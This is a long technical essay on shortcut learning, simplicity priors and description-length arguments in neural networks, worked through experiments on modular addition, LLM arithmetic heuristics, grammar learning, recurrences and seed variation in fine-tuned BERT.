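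| | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained from random weights | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |

The 2.8 million bits describe the particular weights that training found, and the same rule might have a much shorter description. Even so, training missed a solution that scored over 3,000 times lower on the measure it was minimising. In a smaller experiment on a simpler task, Shaw and colleagues found a likely reason. The hand-built weights clustered around several values, but during training the code's shared values had merged into a single broad cluster, so precise weights took many bits to describe.

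## What does simplicity on the training data leave undecided?

The transformer that Shaw and colleagues trained on odd and even strings classified every training example correctly but got many out-of-distribution strings wrong. Functions that agree on the training data can differ widely on other inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take a string of seven binary digits and answer yes or no. There are 128 such strings. A network trained on 64 of them can answer either way on each of the other 64, so 2<sup>64</sup> functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the training data perfectly.

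All 2<sup>64</sup> functions that fit the training labels get the same score on any measure that depends only on the answers to the training inputs. This includes training accuracy and any measure of how regular the training answers are. Program length also depends on the program's answers to the other 64 inputs, because a program gives an answer for every input. Choosing the shortest program that fits the training labels therefore picks out one function, but the correct answers to those 64 inputs play no part in the choice.

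The choice is guaranteed to be likely a good one if those 64 inputs were left out at random, but not if they have something in common, such as a 1 in the first position.

### A guarantee for one source of data

The guarantee is a more exact version of the argument that short rules need fewer examples because there are few of them. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution D, and write ℓ(h) for the length of a rule h in bits. Choose a small probability δ for being unlucky in the draw. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples has an error rate on D of at most

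(ℓ(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Yang and colleagues, in their paper on recursive language models, give the standard proof:

1. A rule with error rate p on D gets one random example right with probability 1 − p, and n independent examples right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−np</sup>.
2. If p is above the limit for that rule, this probability is below δ · 2<sup>−ℓ(h)</sup>.
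3. The weights 2<sup>−ℓ(h)</sup> add up to at most one over all rules, so the chance that any rule at all fits the examples by luck while exceeding its limit is at most δ.

With 10,000 examples and a δ of 1%, a 500-bit rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most 3.5%. For a 50-bit rule that fits them all, the limit is 0.4%. So if the 500-bit rule is the intended one and the 50-bit rule is a shortcut, the shortcut has the better guarantee. Both guarantees are still correct, because they apply to new examples from D, where the shortcut may well be right almost every time.

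The first step of the proof assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so p is both the chance that a rule fails on a training example and the error rate that the theorem limits. If the test data come from another distribution, these are two different numbers, and fitting the training examples is evidence about only the first.

The guarantee still partly holds if the second distribution only changes how common each kind of input is. If no input becomes more than c times as likely, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of c. In the Waterbirds training set, 1.2% of the images show waterbirds on land. In a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, these images would be about 21 times as common, so a 3.5% limit on the error rate would rise to 75%. For inputs that never occur in training, c is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

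For real networks, the formula is of little use if ℓ(h) is the space needed to store the weights. With ten million weights of 32 bits each, the limit would drop below 100% only after more than 220 million examples. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, got usable figures by replacing the length of a single rule with P(U), the probability that a network with random weights fits all m training labels. Their limit on the expected error ε is

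−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

They applied it to a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes. For MNIST digits, the limit was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the limit was 48.5% and the measured error was 32.0%. This version also assumes that training tends to end in the larger regions of parameter space, and it too covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

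### Listing the two strings that occurred

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut strictly, as a shorter rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input. In their example, the intended rule accepts a string if it consists of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains all 31 strings of 0s and 1s up to length four, including the empty string. The intended rule accepts only two of them, 01 and 0011.

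A rule that accepts only those two strings classifies all 31 correctly, but it wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string of the same form. In Python, checking a string against the list takes about 17 characters, while testing directly for the whole pattern takes about 33. So a learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its data will choose the list.

The training set has no errors and no gaps below its length limit, so collecting more short strings would not help. Adding longer strings would help, because each new one of the right form lengthens the list of accepted strings without changing the general test.

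In a second example, the inputs are graphs with two marked points. The points lie on opposite sides of a single ring in the positive training examples and on two separate rings in the negative ones. A rule that only checks whether a path connects the points gets every training graph right, so the training set can't distinguish it from the intended rule. But it also wrongly accepts a ring on which the points are adjacent. Unlike the list of strings, this rule looks like a sensible generalisation.

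### A shorter rule can require irrelevant context

Yang and colleagues connect this to how language models solve problems in steps. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes its intermediate steps in one text and can read all the earlier ones at each step. A *recursive model* starts a fresh text for each subproblem and returns only the answer. For example, to compute add(square(double(2)), 1) with all arithmetic modulo 10, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 6, and adds 1 to get 7. When the recursive model does the final addition, its text contains the 6 but not the 4, while a chain-of-thought model's text contains both.

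Their theorem concerns tasks where the right answer depends only on a relevant part of the text, such as the current subproblem. If a rule that takes the whole text as input fits the training set and is strictly shorter than every fitting rule that takes only the relevant part, then it must depend on the irrelevant part. Specifically, it gets at least one training text right that it would get wrong if given only the relevant part.

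The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the rule gave the same answers on the relevant parts alone as on the whole training texts. Then we could apply it to only the relevant parts, and it would fit the training set without being any longer. But we assumed that every rule that reads only the relevant part and fits the training set is longer than this one.

So the theorem shows that if a fitting rule is strictly shorter in the theorem's sense, it fails on at least one familiar subproblem. It doesn't show how common such failures are. It is also about rules, not networks, so it doesn't show that training will find the shorter rule. And a rule can depend on irrelevant text without being strictly shorter. Yang and colleagues construct a case where a learner that reads everything settles on a 2-bit rule that fails, although a learner restricted to the relevant part could have used a 1-bit rule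 that works. If the training set already includes each relevant part as a separate example, no fitting rule can be strictly shorter.

### Networks that evaluate expressions

To see what trained networks do, Yang and colleagues generated random expressions from functions such as addition, squaring, maximum and factorial. They trained two transformers, each with six layers and roughly ten million weights, on the same expressions. The *full-trace learner* was given each calculation as one long text, and the *restricted learner* was given each subproblem separately.

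With enough training examples, both the restricted learner and the full-trace learner reached near-perfect accuracy on new expressions from the same generator, though the restricted learner needed fewer. The theory also predicts no large difference here. A full-trace transformer can provably imitate a restricted one with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights, so the upper bound on its in-distribution error is worse by roughly a constant factor at most.

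Then they trained both on calculations of up to 595 tokens (a token here is a digit, a function name or a symbol) and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Length as a multiple of the training limit | Full-trace learner | Restricted learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
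| 3 to 5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The full-trace learner's accuracy ends up at about the level of guessing a digit at random. Its accuracy also fell, but more gradually, when the test expressions were nested more deeply than the training ones. The restricted learner's decline on the longest calculations comes partly from subproblems longer than any it had trained on. Excluding expressions that contain such subproblems raises its accuracy from 76.4% to 85.0%.

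The full-trace learner's failures in this table may come from text positions it was not trained on, rather than from a shortcut breaking down. Both networks learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text. Training gives the full-trace learner no examples of positions far beyond the 595-token limit, so it may fail there whatever rule it has learned. The restricted learner mostly stays within positions it was trained on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the length and depth tests do not identify what the full-trace learner learned.

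For that, they planted shortcuts in the training data. One used expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long calculation with the result z. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equals z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. At test time, they drew Y without this constraint. If Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but a network that copies z from the middle of the text still answers 3. The restricted learner cannot copy z during the final addition, because it receives only the result of the squaring, which is 1 whether z is 1, 3, 7 or 9.

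They built six such tasks, each with 300 test expressions on which the planted signal no longer matched the answer. The full-trace learner scored at least 99.7% on the training distribution in all six tasks. The table gives percentages for the altered test expressions.

| Planted signal | Full-trace accuracy | Full-trace answers that follow the signal | Restricted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the calculation | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
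| A hidden intermediate number | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Sum of the first three values returned | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Sum of the last three values returned | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Sum of the positions where a 0 was returned | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Whether the answer stands at an odd or even position | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

The last task has only two possible answers, so a network that guessed would follow the signal half the time. In the other tasks, a random mistake would match a particular digit about one time in ten. These results are therefore much better evidence of shortcuts than the length test. The test expressions also contain the same kinds of calculation as the training expressions, so unfamiliar positions are unlikely to be the cause.

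These results are weaker evidence that the network learned these rules because they were shorter. Yang and colleagues did not measure the length of any rule. Copying a digit is plausibly simpler than adding two digits. But to use the third shortcut, the network has to find three values inside the calculation and add them. The intended last step adds only two values, which the network has to be able to do anyway for other parts of the expression. In an ordinary programming language, the third shortcut looks longer than the rule it displaced. It may be short in whatever code suits a transformer, but this experiment cannot show whether it is.

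Yang and colleagues excluded designs in which the restricted learner could infer the planted signal from its own text, because it could then learn the same shortcut. Restricting the input prevents the shortcut only when the learner can't infer the signal from the input that remains.

### Where researchers have measured complexity

Much of the evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from measuring the complexity of functions directly, so it matters which inputs the measurement covers. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven Boolean inputs, like the one in the opening example, and two hidden layers. They set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded each resulting function as a string of 128 outputs, one for every possible input. They estimated each string's complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans a string and builds a dictionary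 of the segments in it. A constant string gets a complexity of 7 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 128), and any other string gets 7 bits per dictionary entry, with the number of entries averaged over forward and backward scans. The functions that appeared frequently all had low complexity.

The result depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues used numerical order and consider the effect negligible for simple orderings like that.

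Nobody can list every possible photograph, so for a convolutional network they used a random sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, the share of those images that have a very similar input with a different label. The measure covers the 1,000 images and their immediate surroundings. Here too, simpler labellings were more probable.

Mingard and colleagues also used Boolean functions and images. They defined a function by its outputs on the training and test inputs together, with both sets drawn from the same source. In the Boolean case, these were all 128 inputs, half for training and half for testing. For images, they computed the critical sample ratio on 1,000 MNIST digits.

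The main advance of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) was to vary the strength of the bias. In networks with tanh units, a wider spread of initial weights makes complex functions more probable. With the usual spread, a function of complexity K had a probability of roughly 2<sup>−K</sup>. There are about 2<sup>K</sup> functions of that complexity, so every level of complexity had a similar total probability. With a spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average one, but there were so many complex functions that they were more probable in total, and the trained networks did much worse on simple targets. The journal version drops the question mark from the paper's earlier title and claims in its abstract that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions.

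This is good evidence that the bias helps networks generalise in-distribution. It is less relevant to shortcuts, because the inputs are split at random between training and test. The Boolean measurements cover every possible input, but no type of input is absent from training. The image measurements cover a sample from the same source as the training data. In 1,000 pictures from the waterbirds training distribution, about 50 would show a bird on the wrong background, and a rule based on background and one based on anatomy would give different answers on those. In 1,000 of Shah and colleagues' collages, the digit and the vehicle would always indicate the same label, so a rule based on either would give the same answers.

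### Two rules that tie on four inputs

An example with three switches, a, b and c, shows the tie. One rule copies the position of a, and the other outputs 1 if b and c are in different positions. The training set is the first four rows.

| a, b, c | Copy a | b differs from c | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
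| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Both rules output 0, 0, 1, 1 on the training inputs, so any measure computed from those outputs alone gives them the same complexity. Their outputs differ on all four other inputs.

Most measures give the two rules different values when computed over all eight inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured complexity by the number of operations in the smallest logical formula for a function. The first rule copies a, which takes no operations, while the second compares b with c, which takes five if each "not" counts, as in "(b and not c) or (c and not b)". Another of their measures is how often the answer changes when one switch flips, which is one time in three for the first rule and two in three for the second. The critical sample ratio is the same for both, since under either rule every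 input has at least one neighbour with the opposite answer.

So a wider domain can break the tie, but it may favour the shortcut. If the task was to report whether b and c differ, copying a is the shortcut, and it is the simpler rule over the full domain. The shortcut is also simpler in the string example. The list accepts two of the roughly two million strings of 0s and 1s up to length 20, while the intended rule accepts ten, and a pattern of answers with two exceptions takes fewer bits to describe than one with ten.

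The correct label for any one of the four missing inputs would rule out copying *a*, however short that rule is.

### Who chooses the wider domain?

Measuring simplicity over a wider domain therefore has to be distinguished from measuring error there, which requires labels. Simplicity can be measured without them, because a network returns an output for any input of the right size. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits, so there are 2<sup>24,576</sup> possible images, and almost all of them look like static. A network could behave erratically on static and still recognise trucks well, or behave simply on static and recognise trucks badly. A useful measurement has to concentrate on a small part of this space, and the training data do not determine which part.

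For the waterbirds, an obvious choice is equal numbers of every kind of bird on every kind of background, but this assumes that the background should not matter. Yang and colleagues made the same kind of decision in their experiments when they marked off each subproblem as the relevant text. Even giving equal weight to all 128 Boolean inputs is a choice, though a natural one for a toy problem.

Measuring error on the wider domain also requires correct answers for it. If a learner then trains on examples from that domain, the domain becomes the training distribution and the guarantee applies to it. A shortcut's mistakes on the wider domain count towards the crossover size only if training includes the inputs where they occur, because in Marty and colleagues' calculation an input that never occurs in training adds nothing to the description length of the labels.

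The choice of domain is separate from the choice of code. A code with knowledge of the task built in can make the intended rule short, and using such a code might have led a learner to compare b with c from the start. But the code's designer would have had to know which rule to make short, and could not have learned that from the four training examples.

Knowledge about the task can also be as vague as knowing that it is hard. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very simple system does well on such a problem, even on held-out test data, it is probably using a shortcut that will fail on somewhat different data. This reasoning relies on the problem's history, which scores on the training inputs don't reflect. The paper recommends it only for difficult problems,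 and it would be bad advice for the strings of 0s and 1s, where the intended rule is itself short.

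## When does a preference for simplicity favour a general algorithm?

In most of the examples so far, the general rule took more bits than the shortcut, so a preference for simplicity worked against it. Arithmetic seems different because memorising sums takes more bits for every new sum, whereas a procedure for addition stays the same length however many sums it covers. This suggests that a learner that prefers short rules will switch from memorising to calculating once it has seen enough examples.

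The argument is correct, but it compares the compact algorithm only with a lookup table. The two-part code favours the algorithm only if it gives a shorter total length than every alternative, including a single shortcut and a collection of heuristics that each narrow the answer down a little. Either of these could give a shorter total than the algorithm, even on data where the lookup table could not.

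### Four ways to add modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and storing each answer takes log<sub>2</sub> 113, or about 6.8 bits, so a complete table takes about 87,000 bits. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of the pairs. The answers to those pairs, about 3,830 in all, take about 26,100 bits.

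In Python, the procedure is `(a+b)%113`, which takes nine characters, or 72 bits. But the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so a fair count also includes the bits needed to specify which symbol stands for which number. There are 113! possible assignments, so this adds about 612 bits.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the training answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 26,100 | 0 | 26,100 |
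| Single shortcut, using one of the two numbers | a few | 26,100 | just over 26,100 |
| 100 heuristics about ranges | 1,300 | 16,100 | 17,400 |
| Algorithm | 690 | 0 | 690 |

The single shortcut saves nothing because one operand alone gives no information about the answer. If the first number is 40, all 113 answers are still equally likely, because each possible second number gives a different one.

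The heuristics in the table divide the numbers into ten ranges. One might be that a number in the twenties plus a number in the forties gives an answer between 60 and 78. Each heuristic leaves about 20 possible answers, which reduces the information needed to specify each answer from 6.8 bits to about 4.2. Narrower ranges reduce the total a little, but never below about 15,600 bits, because the number of heuristics grows with the square of the number of ranges.

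So a preference for simplicity clearly favours the algorithm over all three alternatives here. The algorithm becomes preferable to the table after about 100 examples, and the heuristics are both longer and less accurate than the algorithm.

### What the network learned

Nanda and colleagues' networks soon fitted all the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. The trained network in their main experiment, a transformer with one layer, adds two numbers a and b as follows:

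1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these with the standard trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest score.

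With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would get a score of 0.998. Which wrong answer comes closest depends on the frequency, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components for those five frequencies in the network's outputs, its loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines, the network did worse than guessing. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result, and *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers learned one of two such circular algorithms.

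It is less clear that simplicity explains the result. The network memorised first, built the algorithm between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, and only then dropped the memorised answers. It was trained with *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. By the count above, an idealised learner would have switched to the algorithm after about 100 pairs, but these networks had 3,830 and never generalised without weight decay or some other regularisation.

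According to Nanda and colleagues, the network switches from memorisation to the general algorithm because the algorithm fits the data with smaller weights. But small weights are not the same as a short description, so the experiment is more direct evidence that weight decay favours the algorithm than that networks prefer short rules.

### Ordinary addition gives partial credit

The ordinary sum of two random numbers from 0 to 99 takes about 7.4 bits to state. Knowing one of the numbers reduces this to 6.6 bits, because a large number makes a large sum more likely. Knowing only both tens digits, or only both units digits, reduces it to 4.0 bits.

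A learner can also partly predict the answer in modular addition, as the range heuristics show, but only by combining both numbers. In ordinary addition, each number alone helps predict the sum, and the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the sum.

An idealised learner that prefers short descriptions would choose `a+b`, which is shorter than any rule about tens digits and always right. But a network changes its weights in small steps, and each heuristic reduces the loss as soon as the network learns it. A procedure with carrying may reduce the loss only when several parts work together. Training could therefore favour heuristics even where the algorithm has the shorter description.

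Networks trained on ordinary addition don't always learn heuristics. *Clustering and Alignment* cites a 2024 study by Quirke and Barez of transformers that learned multi-digit addition. These networks divided the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different algorithms for different digit positions.

### Heuristics inside language models

General-purpose language models, by contrast, seem to have learned arithmetic without a general algorithm, at least in 2024. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which had learned arithmetic only from general training text. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =" without writing out any working.

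To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced each component's activity with its activity on a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough to get the answers right. For each arithmetic operation, 91% of these neurons matched a pattern that people can describe. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Many of them slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and together these increases usually give the right answer the highest score.

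Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums that heuristic applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other sums. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of heuristics. The neurons matching the sums it got wrong added less to the score of the correct answer.

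In Pythia, the same kind of mechanism already produced most correct answers at training step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest point at which the model was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that it had replaced an earlier mechanism, or that an algorithm later took over, as one did in modular addition.

Llama3-8B has a separate symbol for each number from 0 to 1,000. About 500,000 sums have a total of at most 1,000, so a full table would take about 5 million bits. Three thousand heuristics at 30 bits each would take 90,000 bits. The expression `a+b` takes 24 bits, plus about 8,500 to specify which symbol stands for which number. By this rough count, the heuristics are much shorter than the table but about ten times as long as the algorithm, and they make mistakes. A simplicity prior based on this code would therefore favour the algorithm over the heuristics.

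Nikankin and colleagues suggest that a model that reads single digits might work differently. The methods people learn at school require separating a number into digits, which the models they studied can't read off directly because a number like 226 reaches them as one symbol. The researchers also chose the types of heuristic themselves, so these categories may only approximate what the neurons do. The models date from 2021 to 2024, so the study does not establish how newer ones do arithmetic.

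### Hierarchical and linear grammars

Grammar allows a more direct test, because researchers can write down the competing rules and calculate their lengths. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the verb agrees with "zebra", the head of the subject. A *hierarchical* rule gets this right by grouping words into phrases. A *linear* rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, "yaks", and produces "swim". Both rules fit the training data if, in every sentence, the head of the subject and the noun nearest before the verb are both singular or both plural.

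Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, wrote a hierarchical and a linear grammar and kept only the sentence types that both could produce. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. They also considered a list of all the sentence types, which is a lookup table, and a *one-state* grammar that lets any category follow any other. They gave each grammar a prior that favours fewer categories and fewer rules, then added the cost of the sentence types under it. Here are their results converted to bits:

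| Grammar | Bits for the grammar, 120 types | Bits for the data, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 529 | 922 | **1,451** | 293 |
| Linear | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 317 |
| List | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 449 |
| One-state | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | **248** |

The hierarchical grammar is shorter than the linear one, even though its rule may sound more complicated, because it can reuse the same phrase wherever a noun occurs. The linear grammar has to repeat much of that structure. With the 120 types, the hierarchical grammar needs 38 production rules and the linear one needs 63. With only 12 types, there is too little variety to justify the length of either grammar, and the crude one-state grammar has the shortest total length.

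Transformers trained on the 120 types followed the hierarchical rule for nearly 100% of main verbs in new sentences where the rules disagree. Those trained on the 12 types scored about 50%, which indicates no preference for either rule, and changing the number of layers did not help. The 50% score matches the calculation, because the one-state grammar has no agreement rule. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, which is appropriate given that they have two datasets.

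The way they count the data is a bigger problem. The calculation includes each sentence type once, but each network trained on 50,000 sentences. If it included every sentence, the encoded data would be over 400 times as long, and the list would have the shortest total length. By their figures, the linear grammar's total would become shorter than the hierarchical grammar's after about 1,300 sentences, and the list's would be the shortest from about 11,000. The list fits the training data most closely because the other grammars assign some probability to sentence types that never occur there.

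Ahuja and colleagues count sentence types because they want to model syntax rather than word frequency. Their result therefore supports the simplicity explanation only if the variety of sentences affects what a transformer learns and the number of sentences does not. The calculation assumes this without testing it, though it could be true.

The training objective also mattered. Across five grammatical tasks, networks consistently learned the hierarchical rule only when they were trained to predict every word of the text. These networks averaged about 75% accuracy at turning English statements into questions, and some seeds reached 100%. Networks trained to predict only the answer often failed to learn the rule. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that phrase structure makes the whole sentence easier to predict. The complexity of a hierarchical grammar is then justified because it improves many predictions,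 but it might not be if the network only has to move one verb to the front of a question.

### A shortcut with fewer terms

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue sequences of numbers modulo 127. In one task, each number is the sum of the previous three:

q<sub>t</sub> = q<sub>t−1</sub> + q<sub>t−2</sub> + q<sub>t−3</sub>.

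Subtracting the same equation for q<sub>t−1</sub> gives another formula,

q<sub>t</sub> = 2q<sub>t−1</sub> − q<sub>t−4</sub>,

which is equally accurate and combines only two numbers. But it needs four earlier numbers, so it can't predict the fourth number in a sequence. Chen and colleagues call this a delay of one. Other rules have shortcuts with longer delays, which leave more predictions uncovered.

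With delays of up to 3, the networks readily learned the shortcut and struggled to learn the original rule. With delays of 5 and 7, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With delays of 9 and 13, they learned the original rule directly. To tell which one a network had learned, Chen and colleagues gave it random numbers that followed neither the shortcut nor the original rule, so the two predicted different answers.

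In a code that uses about 7 bits per coefficient, a simplicity prior based on description length would favour the original rule over the shortcut, even at the shortest delay. The original rule takes 21 bits. The shortcut takes about the same, with 14 bits for its coefficients and a few more to specify which earlier numbers it uses. But the shortcut leaves one answer per sequence unexplained, and encoding those answers for 300,000 training sequences takes about 2.1 million bits.

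The networks probably preferred the shortcut because combining two numbers is easier for them to learn than combining three. In line with this, when the original rule had four terms, they succeeded only when there was a two-term shortcut. When the first prediction counted 40 times as much in the loss, the networks learned the original three-term rule at every position, but they took longer to get the later positions right.

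### Filling in a missing part of a rule

If a network has learned most of a rule, a preference for simplicity might also fill in the rest. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested something close to this with a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray excluded the outcome for one of them from the training loss wherever it occurred.

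Changing any one cell reverses the answer, so the three patterns most like the missing one all have the opposite answer and would mislead a learner that goes by similarity. A rule that makes an exception for the missing pattern also fits the seven visible ones, but it takes more bits to state than the plain rule.

Two-layer transformers recovered the missing outcome in 8 of 80 runs after 50 passes through the data. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

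The networks probably succeeded mainly because training gave them indirect evidence about the missing pattern, not because they preferred simplicity. They predicted four time steps in a row, using their own predictions as the next input, so a wrong value for the missing pattern caused errors in later cells that did count towards the loss. Gray calculated that two steps are enough to determine the missing outcome and that one step never is. On a more complicated rule with 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, all ten networks succeeded with four steps. With one step, none did, and their accuracy of 63.1% on the hidden patterns was about what one gets by always giving the most common answer. Because the networks relied on indirect evidence, the paper's title slightly overstates what they achieved. Without that evidence, a preference for shorter rules was not enough for them to learn the missing outcomes.

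Gray also trained networks on calculations with two operations in a row, each time leaving out one of the 49 possible pairs. On the four left-out pairs tested, accuracy ranged from 28% to 73% when the networks learned to write out the intermediate results, and from 6% to 33% when they did not. Here the networks had seen each operation in other pairs, so they could reuse it.

### Conditions for the algorithm to win

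A general algorithm has the lowest total description length only if every shorter rule leaves many bits of the labels unexplained. Modular addition meets this condition well. The waterbirds task does not, because a rule based on the background gets 95% of the labels right, which leaves very few bits for a rule based on the bird's anatomy to save.

The data also have to be varied. Repeating the same few examples doesn't make a lookup table longer, which is why a list of two strings could beat the general rule for strings of 0s and 1s. Examples that separate the rules matter most. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 sentences that only the hierarchical rule fits to 100,000 ambiguous examples, the networks soon generalised perfectly. Before adding those sentences, the researchers could switch off parts of a network and uncover a smaller one that followed the linear rule, but afterwards they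 could no longer find one.

More variety doesn't always help a network generalise, though. Chen and colleagues trained networks on sequences from two different rules without indicating which rule applied. The networks generalised the second rule from 30% of its possible examples, but failed to do so when the researchers added 5% of the first rule's examples. They couldn't generalise the first rule from 30% of its examples until the researchers added half of the second rule's.

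Finally, the *architecture* must be able to express the algorithm briefly, given the form of its input. A two-layer transformer learned ten recurrence rules when a tag before each number named the rule to use, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the sequence. Applying a rule takes the same few operations in both cases, but inferring the rule adds another computation.

Even then, training may not find the algorithm. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on four untagged rules at once, the networks fitted the training sequences but stayed near chance on new ones, even with 12 layers. When they introduced rules one at a time, a four-layer network learned ten.

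## Do identical training runs learn the same rule?

Ahuja and colleagues' networks learned to turn English statements into questions perfectly with some seeds but not with others. The runs differed only in their seed, which sets the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. The architecture, training examples and objective therefore can't explain why only some networks learned the hierarchical rule. To find out how often networks learn each rule, researchers repeat the same training with many seeds and test each network on inputs where the candidate rules give different outputs.

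### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times. BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on ordinary text, and *fine-tuning* means training it further on a specific task. The task here was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run used the same examples, from a dataset called MNLI, and the same initial BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier added on top.

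All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new examples from the same source. They all got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts that networks tend to learn from MNLI. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. That answer is wrong for the pairs below. The last three columns give percentage accuracy across the 100 runs, and guessing would score 50%.

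| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
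| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

None of the runs learned a general rule, which would score close to 100% in every row. They differed in how closely they followed the word-overlap shortcut, but all of them almost always followed it on the passive sentences in the last row.

The small spread on MNLI is close to what chance alone would produce. Any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. If their disagreements were independent across examples, accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most 0.19 percentage points, and the best and worst of 100 runs would typically be about 0.9 points apart. The actual gap was 1.2 points. Jordan (2023) made a similar argument in *Calibrated Chaos* about image classifiers, whose scores vary between runs on a particular test set but hardly at all on the distribution behind it.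 Chance of this kind can't explain the differences on HANS. Even with only 100 test pairs, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but the actual standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks. In one by Weber and others, 50 networks consistently scored above 99% in-distribution but ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% on one out-of-distribution test. The BERT experiment found such variation with natural sentences that nobody had selected to make the rule ambiguous.

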